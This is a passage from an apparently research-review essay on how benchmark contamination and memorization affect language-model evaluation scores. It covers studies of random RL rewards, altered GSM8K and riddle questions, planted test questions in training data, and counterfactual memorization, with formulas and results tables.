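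reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 100 and the model answers 100.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.002, or about 0.8.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Rewards that favored wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

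Formatting partly explains why random rewards had seemed to work on MATH-500. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on the problems in plain text, but only 50.6% when they were in the standard chat format. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the chat format.

The other is a bias in the training algorithm, which discourages updates that change a token's probability by more than about 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, it discourages moves below 0.4 or above 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the algorithm doesn't discourage any increase. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already strongly favors, which on memorized problems is usually the right answer.

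The study badly weakens the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, because the gains appeared on a contaminated test but not reliably on a clean one. Wu and colleagues also say they have ruled out the rival explanation, that Qwen2.5 benefits because it is good at mathematics. This is less certain, because long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in many ways besides being new, and skill as well as memorization can make a model confident of an answer. A better test would use new competition problems as hard as the old ones.

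The Qwen3 models, released in 2025, are the newest in the study. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but the version with further training completed only 7.4%, although it had presumably seen the same text. Failing to detect contamination does not show that there is none, and *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that completion tests work much less well when the training data contain paraphrased questions.

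### New names and numbers

The best-known test with altered questions is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. The researchers hypothesized that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

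Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Recall would produce this difference, because a remembered answer is still right when only the names change. Ordinary arithmetic mistakes would also produce it.

Many of the gaps were also too small to distinguish from chance. For two independent sets of questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

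where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. Phi-3-mini got 85% of the 100 original questions right and 80.7% of the 5,000 new versions, a gap of 4.3 points:

4.3 points ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100 + 0.807 × 0.193 ÷ 5,000) = 4.3 ± 7.1 points

The true difference could be from an 11-point drop to a 3-point improvement, so a gap of 4.3 points may well be noise. Almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 original questions, and generating more versions of them would not reduce it. Comparing the 1,205 GSM1k problems with the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K gives a margin of error of only about 2.8 points at 85% accuracy, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 points.

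The formula is only approximate here, because the new questions are versions of the old ones. Another way to judge the gap is to divide the new questions into 50 sets, each with one version of every original. Phi-3-mini's scores on these sets had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Its score on the originals was about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, and roughly one set in seven would be at least that far from the average, in either direction, by luck.

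Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless found that most of the gaps they tested were statistically significant. They had treated the score on the original questions as exact, which makes Phi-3-mini's gap about ten standard errors wide. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that both scores come from samples of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

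Even a drop across many models could be due to chance, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would show a drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Their analysis allowed each template its own level of difficulty:

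log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of being a new version + difficulty of the template

They repeatedly resampled the templates to see how much the estimated effect varied, and found that scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. To allow for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question, so that 5, 20 and 300 give 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5. After they controlled for this measure, the effect was no longer significant for half of those 8 models.

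The assumption of equal difficulty therefore fails for GSM-Symbolic, though it's unclear by how much. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked two of the models they tested and found that both could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. With only 100 templates, a statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that there was no drop. Some of the small models of 2023 and 2024 probably were less reliable on new numbers, but even in 2024 GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

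### Irrelevant details

The same group reported much larger drops when they added an irrelevant detail to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

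A drop of 30 points is too large to be noise, but it may have a cause other than a failure of reasoning. People seldom mention small kiwis for no reason, so a solver might assume that the questioner wants to leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test of this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude wrote new distracting details. GPT-5.5 then removed every detail that a reasonable solver might use, which left only 117 of 945 questions. Before this filtering, the models' accuracy dropped much as it had in the original study. On the questions that remained, it dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

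The test included the same 2024 version of GPT-4o, so better models cannot explain the difference. The filtering is a weakness because it relied on a language model to identify irrelevant details, and it may have kept those least likely to mislead language models. Having people judge the details would be better. Still, the result is good evidence that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions, and that clearly irrelevant details rarely cause current models to make mistakes.

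### Replacing the right answer

In a multiple-choice test, a model can sometimes pick the right option because it has memorized that option along with the question. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, prevented this by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models, and several large models did worse than random guessing. The drops were larger on public tests than on a private one, which suggests some contamination.

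The altered questions are also harder, because the solver must reject every wrong option instead of recognizing the right one. Someone with an independent 90% chance of rejecting each of three wrong options will reject all three only 73% of the time. Scores below chance point to another problem. Even a model that knew nothing would sometimes guess "None of the other answers", so a model that scores below chance must be biased against that option or toward the wrong ones. The comparison between public and private tests is better evidence of memorization than the drop itself, because both tests were altered in the same way.

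Recent models trained for reasoning had much smaller drops than the others, so the effect persists but is shrinking.

### Riddles without the trick

The most recent of these studies, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), also tested people. It took 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the timing needs no explanation.

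Nine models each answered every question ten times, and 100 people each answered six questions. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and recorded how often it reproduced the rest almost word for word. The table shows the results in percent.

| Solver | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
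| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | – |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

Greater difficulty doesn't explain this drop well, because people found the altered riddles much easier than the originals. In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is some of the better behavioral evidence for the retrieval view, because recall predicts both the successes and the failures.

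Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but solved 86% of the altered ones. Memorizing a riddle evidently does not prevent a model from solving an altered version.

The models may also have failed because they answered without working through the problem. None of them used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so a model that usually works through a problem first had little chance to catch its mistake. The results therefore do not show whether these leading models of early 2026, or the newer ones that have replaced them, would fail with extended reasoning turned on.

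People also missed about one in five of the altered riddles, and nobody takes this as proof that people can't reason. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but could not do the same for the models. Someone who has heard the riddle about the horse many times might also answer "the horse is called Sunday" before noticing the word "Monday".

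### Why stronger models often have smaller gaps

On most of these tests, the stronger models of the time had smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for this pattern in GSM1k. The developers of the best models may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the best models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They favor the second because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

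A strong model may have memorized a benchmark and still score just as well on new questions, because it could have solved the benchmark anyway. Lan and colleagues found support for this by cutting short a model's written reasoning. The less reasoning they allowed, the larger the difference in accuracy between contaminated and clean questions. A small gap between scores on the benchmark and on new questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's training data were clean. A high score on the new questions is much stronger evidence that the model can solve such problems without stored answers.

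## Experiments that add test questions to the training data

A search can show that a test question is in a model's training data, but not whether the model needed to see it there to answer it. To find out, researchers plant test questions in a corpus themselves, train a model on it and measure the difference:

effect of contamination = accuracy on planted questions − accuracy on comparable questions left out

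The test questions that end up in an ordinary training corpus may be easier or more famous than the rest. When researchers choose at random which questions to add, the added questions and the omitted ones are equally hard on average, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups is the effect of adding the questions to the training data.

Some researchers train two models whose data differ only in the planted questions. Others train a single model and plant some questions many times, some a few times and some never. The second design takes less compute, but it works only if seeing one question does not help the model answer another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found near-duplicate questions in all seven of the common benchmarks they used. After removing these, they trained one model until it got over 97% of the planted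 questions right. On questions it had not seen, it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a model trained without planted questions.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added questions from ELLie, a test of sentences with words left out, to the training data. They later noticed that many ELLie questions share an opening sentence, which left overlaps between the added questions and those held out for testing. Models trained with the added questions got more than half of the held-out ones right, while models trained without them got almost none.

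### How many copies it takes

Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the DeepMind model that popularized it. They scattered multiple-choice questions through the training text. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of times a question appeared.

| Parameters | Never | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
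|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Adding four copies of a test question to the training data raised scores by 6 percentage points for the smallest model and about 16 for the largest. The largest model scored 67.6% with the copies and would still have scored 52% without them, so contamination accounts for only part of its score.

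In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. Writing out a solution is harder, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured how much contamination it takes for a model to do this. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, again on 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without the test set, and it jumped at around 100 copies.

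A hundred copies is a very large dose for models this small. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so its share of the corpus is

share = copies × 1.4 million ÷ (20 × number of parameters)

For the largest model, 100 copies made up 2% of the training text. For the smallest, they made up 21%.

A single copy had almost no effect on the answers, but it had a clear effect on the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of models of different sizes:

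loss = floor + a × (computation)^−α

The floor is the loss that a model would approach with unlimited computation. For the clean corpus it was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.594, or 2.7%, for each correct token. With one copy of the test set in the corpus, almost all the models had a loss below that floor. With 316 copies, the floor fell to 0.0347, which corresponds to a typical probability of 97%.

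Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy of the test can lower loss more than an infinite amount of computation on clean text, if the curve holds at every scale. That is a big assumption, because they fitted the curve to five small models, and larger models trained on ordinary web text almost certainly give mathematical text an average probability above 2.7% per token. A safer conclusion is that loss can reveal exposure to test questions even when the model saw too few copies to change its answers.

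### Recall without a method

To test whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers. Even with 316 copies of the originals in their training data, the models solved at most one altered problem in 5,000. The retrieval view predicts this result, but the clean models could not solve competition problems either, so the test had little chance of detecting a learned method in models of this size.

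Their recall also depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, while at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. For models with 1,000 copies in their data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of clean models.

The longer the solution a model recites, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2%. In the largest model trained on 316 copies of the test questions, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Someone who understands a problem can word each step in several ways, so a change of word should do less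 harm. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using temperature to detect contamination in models whose training data are private, but they have tried it only on models that could not solve the problems except by reciting.

The Hubble experiments provide better evidence of recall, because the models could already do some of the tasks. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and planted each test item between 0 and 256 times. For the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Planting mostly did not improve accuracy on unseen items from the same benchmark, apart from small gains on PopQA (short factual questions) and some versions of HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).

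Adding test questions to the training data did harm on WinoGrande, a benchmark that asks which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. Its items come in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. For example, in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Wei and colleagues added only one item from each pair to the training data. The models then did worse on the other item than on unrelated items that were also left out of the training data.

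A model that recalled the planted answer would make this mistake. Lack of ability cannot explain it, because the 8-billion-parameter models trained without the planted questions scored 66% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Contamination made the models less reliable on questions similar to the planted ones.

### How later training erases leaked questions

More training text weakens the effect of leaked test questions by making them a smaller share of the data and giving the model time to forget them.

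Schaeffer and colleagues tested the first by training on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, all of it fresh. The extra text improved predictions of MATH solutions in clean models but worsened them in heavily contaminated ones. Wei and colleagues likewise found that planted text left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion.

To isolate forgetting, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of training. They used the 124-million-parameter model, for which the Chinchilla amount is about 2.5 billion tokens. After one more Chinchilla amount of new, clean text, the model still did better on the planted questions than on unseen ones. After five, it no longer did better, even on planted questions it had seen 144 times. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model kept some of its advantage.

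The same team added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After they continued training for 13% of the time remaining in the original run, the gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The fraction of an early update that directly remains in the finished model is

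remaining fraction = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

where γ is the learning rate at each later step and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this formula implies. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a rough guide, as they acknowledge, because an early update also affects the course of all the later ones.

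Timing matters as much as the number of copies. When Wei and colleagues planted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they planted items only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread the items throughout training. A corpus search that shows a question is in the training data, but not when the model saw it, misses much of what determines the question's effect.

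### What post-training brings back

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether leaked test questions that a model seems to have forgotten can affect its scores again after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They used four public models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3, and continued pretraining two versions of each for 25 billion tokens. One version saw five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens, and the other was trained without them.

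The contaminated version did much better at first, but its advantage was close to zero by the end of this pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which did not include the test items. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions for some copies of each version and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO for others. In their GRPO runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and was trained to favor those that scored best.

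After either method, the contaminated version was usually more than 2 points ahead on the leaked benchmarks, and up to 4 points ahead for the smallest model. The leaked questions evidently had a lasting effect that did not show in the earlier scores.

To find out whether the advantage was limited to those questions, the researchers also tested the models on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models gained almost no extra advantage on these tests. After GRPO they did somewhat better on them too. For mathematics, the researchers compared the two advantages:

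excess = advantage on GSM8K − advantage on GSMPlus

With supervised fine-tuning, the excess grew with model size, so larger models had larger gains specific to the leaked test. With GRPO, it shrank and even became negative, meaning the contaminated model's lead was larger on the altered questions than on the leaked ones.

These differences are small. By the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use for their error bars, the difference between two accuracies near 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a margin of error of about 3.8 points. The real margin may be narrower because both models answer the same questions, or wider because the formula leaves out random variation between training runs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 3-point lead is about five problems. Similar results across several models make the overall pattern more believable than any single comparison.

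It is also unclear what the models learned from the leaked questions that raised their scores on other tests. GSMPlus is made from those questions, so a model might do better on it by recalling the originals. HumanEval avoids this problem, but Kocyigit and Yildirim planted the test items in the same prompt format they used for evaluation, and they suspect that this contributed to the wider gains. That seems likely, because both versions of each model had trained on 6.5 billion tokens of other mathematical text, and five copies of a short test could add little new mathematics to that.

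Their "clean" models may already have seen some of the test questions. Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5 models can complete many published mathematics problems from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some public base models, which have had only pretraining, reproduce whole test questions with their reference answers. The comparison still measures the effect of five additional copies, but the first few copies might have had a larger effect.

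Schaeffer and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems improved a model's predictions of the test solutions when the model had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, and made them worse when it had seen more. In most cases, the same fine-tuning improved predictions on altered problems. The models were apparently learning something general while losing the solutions they had memorized. A model's benchmark score can therefore drop after fine-tuning even as the ability the benchmark is meant to measure improves.

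### Leaked questions and learned methods

The GRPO results suggest that a model can both have seen a question in training and have learned a method for answering it, though people often treat these as alternative explanations. A leaked question with its solution is also a worked example, so training on it may improve a wider skill. The murder mysteries of Spiesberger and colleagues led to the same conclusion, since fine-tuning on versions of some mysteries helped as much with other mysteries as with those.

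A correct answer to a question in the training data doesn't show that a model can answer new ones, so evidence of a general method has to come from other questions. Training the Hubble models on one WinoGrande item made them worse at the version with the opposite answer, which suggests they had not learned a general method. An advantage on separately written problems, such as those in HumanEval, would be evidence for one if it held up in a larger test and did not come from the prompt format.

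### Whether the results apply to larger models

None of these experiments used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and the number of copies it takes to affect a small model is a poor guide to the number for a large one, because larger models memorize more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation test items and their translations to the training data. Scores rose 2.5 times as much for an 8-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained up to 30 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

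But developers also train large models on far more text. Llama 3's training data had 15 trillion tokens, and one copy of the MATH test set would make up about 0.00001% of them. A developer would have to include more than 200,000 copies to reach 2%, the share at which Schaeffer's largest model began to recite solutions. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025) proposes that memorization depends on a model's capacity and on how much memorizing the test would reduce its training loss, which depends on the test's share of the corpus. This would explain why the same leak can greatly affect one model and barely affect another. It also suggests that the test's share of the corpus predicts memorization better than the number of copies does, though a large model should need a smaller share than a small one.

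Larger models also forget more slowly. The OLMo model with 7 billion parameters needed about 5.9 times as much new text to forget as the one with 1 billion, which matches the ratio of their sizes. A model has little time to forget test questions that leak late in training or in the fine-tuning data. Some leaks clearly survive in practice. When Qin and colleagues gave models no credit for test questions the models could reproduce, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

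The result least likely to apply to other models is that contaminated models don't learn a method for solving the problems. Schaeffer's models could not do competition mathematics, whether or not their training data included the leaked solutions. A model that already solves half of such problems might learn from a worked solution to another. To test this, researchers would need to add problems to a capable model's training data, apply reinforcement learning, and then give it new problems in a different format.

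## Counterfactual memorization: retraining without a document

Experiments with planted questions cover only the texts researchers choose to plant. Researchers can make the same comparison for any text already in a corpus by training some models with it and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues did this for millions of documents at once in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). The resulting scores are mainly evidence about novelty.

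### The definition and the estimate

The counterfactual memorization of a text x is

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Zhang and colleagues measured each model's performance on x by how often its most probable next token, given the preceding tokens, was correct. *TRAP* (2026) explains that both groups of models learn from the same kind of data, so anything they learn about x from other texts cancels out.

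The definition adapts an earlier one for classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to images. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines an example's label as memorized if a classifier usually gives that label when the example is in its training data, but seldom does when trained on the same data without that example.

Training one model with a text and one without it would not be enough. Two training runs differ anyway, because each has its own random elements, and these differences drown out the effect of a single document. Repeating both runs many times for every document would cost far too much. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put the number of runs at roughly n ÷ σ² for n examples and a standard error of σ, or 5 million runs for 50,000 examples and an error of 0.1. They reduced this to roughly 1 ÷ σ² by using every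 model to score every example. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to text as follows:

1. Draw a random quarter of the corpus, train a model on it, and repeat this 400 times.
2. For a text x, separate the roughly 100 models that trained on x from the roughly 300 that did not.
3. Average each group's accuracy on x and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other text, using the same 400 models.

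They did this for three corpora (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia), with about 2.1 million documents from each. The models had about 112 million parameters. Document rankings from two separate sets of 96 models agreed closely, so 400 models were probably enough.

### Which texts get high scores

Unusual text scored highest, such as tables, passages in several languages and articles in capital letters. An all-capitals announcement from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. Reports of particular events came next. Pages made from a template scored low. A notice about new stock options, one of many that differed mainly in the company and the prices, scored 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them.

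In all three corpora, accuracy was 16 to 17 points higher on training text than on new text, which implies an average score of about 0.16. But the models had trained on their data 60 times, and scores rose with each additional pass. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes, so these figures are a poor guide to how much such models memorize.

About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate in the corpus. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization scores (correlation −0.39). By contrast, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models reproduce a text verbatim more readily when it occurs more often in the training data, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. The two results are compatible because a model can still learn a much-copied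 text from the remaining copies when one is removed.

### Counterfactual influence

The same 400 models can show how one text affects a model's performance on another:

infl(x → y) = average performance on y of models trained with x − average performance on y of models trained without x

Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence. The memorization score is the special case where y is x. If a model answered an exam question by drawing on a single stored document, that document should have a large influence on the answer.

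For most new texts, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The largest influences came from near copies. One news story was in both the training and test sets under two versions of its web address, and the training copy raised accuracy on the test copy by 0.38, exactly as much as it raised accuracy on itself. Medium influences were typically between two reports of the same event. Pairs with an influence below about 0.02 had no visible connection.

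These results provide little evidence about reasoning because the models were small and the texts were not problems to solve. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share a meaning but no wording, but their experiments could not test this.

### When a low score hides memorization

The table shows four comparisons with invented accuracies. In the last two rows, the corpus contains two copies of a worked solution.

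| Text removed | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare text | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A common exercise | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| One of two copies of a solution | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both copies of the solution | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The model depends heavily on having seen the solution, but removing either copy changes nothing because the other copy is enough. Anyone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the model had not memorized the solution. A low score therefore does not show that a model reasons. The result for the common exercise in the second row is just as ambiguous, since the model may have learned a method for such exercises or memorized one of a hundred other copies.

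Training on random subsets makes this problem less severe, because some of the models lack both copies. If a single copy is enough to learn the text, each copy scores

score = (1 − r)ᵏ × (accuracy with any copy − accuracy with none)

where r is the fraction of the corpus in each subset and k is the number of other copies. With subsets of a quarter and one other copy, the score is 0.75 × 0.55, or 0.41. With ten other copies it drops to 0.03.

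Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of near-duplicates in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned 1,000 models, each on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. Some answers were unique, while others came in five versions that differed by a word or so. Answers with near-duplicates had about a third of the memorization score of unique answers (0.50 compared with 1.41, in units of loss), but the models reproduced them much more closely. Their average overlap was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique answers. If training on one near-duplicate had worked as well as training on the original, the score should have been 16 times lower, so the near-duplicates only partly replaced the original.

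They also suggest detecting the problem by dividing the largest influence on a text by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique answers and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates. A ratio near 1 means that another text could have largely the same effect.

Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem either. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies each of made-up 100-token passages into a model's fine-tuning data and tested how well the model's predictions distinguished those passages from unseen ones. The test ranked a seen passage above an unseen one 90% of the time with exact copies, 87% with four tokens changed in each duplicate, and only 59% with a single copy. In the Pile, almost 30% of the passages with exact duplicates also had a near-duplicate of this kind.

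In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, this fell to about 1%, and the passages the models could still complete were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

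Liu and colleagues searched the training data for some of the passages that the retrained models could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, all the completions they saw reconstructed similar text or continued an obvious pattern. This fits the retrieval view, but they had chosen the passages because a model could recite them, so the experiment could not show how models handle problems that require a new solution.

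A better test of reasoning would remove every version of a problem and its answer, but researchers would have to decide what counts as a version. If a model still solves the problem after they have removed every restatement of it, the model did not need a stored answer. If they also remove every text that uses the same algorithm and the model then fails, they have shown only that the model had to learn the algorithm from somewhere, as most people do. What they count as a version could change the result, because most of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's data shared only the algorithm.

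### When a high score reflects a learned method

Suppose the rare text in the table, with a score of 0.52, is the only document in the corpus that explains how to convert dates between two obscure calendars. Models trained on it predict its wording much better than models that were not. They may also have learned to do the conversion, but the memorization score cannot show whether they have, because it covers every token in the document, including names and phrases that a model could not work out by any method.

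A document's influence on new questions can show whether models learned a method from it or only memorized it. Suppose models trained on the document correctly convert 70% of dates that it does not mention, while models trained without it convert 10%. The document's influence on these questions is then 0.60, which is evidence that the models learned a method from it. If they had only memorized the document, its influence on the new dates would be close to zero.

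### Why good learners may have to memorize

Memorization can also help a model with cases it has not seen. Feldman's argument is based on the "long tail" in many kinds of data, where rare cases together make up a large share. A collection of 50,000 bird photographs might include only one of a kakapo, a flightless parrot. Remembering its label will help with future photographs if kakapos appear in about one in 50,000 of all bird photographs, but will hardly ever matter if they appear in one in a billion. The model cannot determine which is true from a single photograph, so if it ignores all such cases, it will lose the useful ones too.

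Feldman calculates the cost for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47 ÷ 50,000 to its error rate on new data. A learner that guesses among ten equally common labels gets nine in ten wrong, so

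added error ≈ 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, when the best possible error rate is about 15%.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on images. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images, they found memorized training images that each had a large effect on a particular test image. Retraining without these images cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45% but barely changed it on the rest.

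These results are good evidence against treating memorization and generalization as opposites, but they don't favor the procedure view. In most of the pairs, the training image and the test image looked very similar, so the classifier may have recognized the test image by that similarity. That is close to what Kambhampati means by approximate retrieval. A general method can also use memorized facts, as when a mathematician recalls an obscure lemma and uses it in a new proof. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) similarly argues that memorizing rare items can help a model handle new combinations of them.

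Feldman's proof is about labels, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such theory applies to typical datasets. The evidence for language models is experimental. Ghosh, Das and colleagues trained models on artificial languages with known grammars in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025). By the time a model's predictions of new strings were at their most accurate, it had always memorized some of the training strings.

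In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, far too little to store most of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens word for word. However, a model could blend its sources without storing them verbatim.

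### Cheaper estimates

Nobody can train 400 copies of a leading model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, need only one training run, provided the developer saved copies of the model along the way. They borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorization = improvement on a batch of text the model trained on − improvement over the same period on text held out of training

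If the log-likelihood of a batch rises by 8 after the model trains on it, and that of held-out text rises by 3, the estimated memorization is 5. This assumes the batch's log-likelihood would also have risen by 3 if the model had not trained on it, which is plausible when the texts are in random order.

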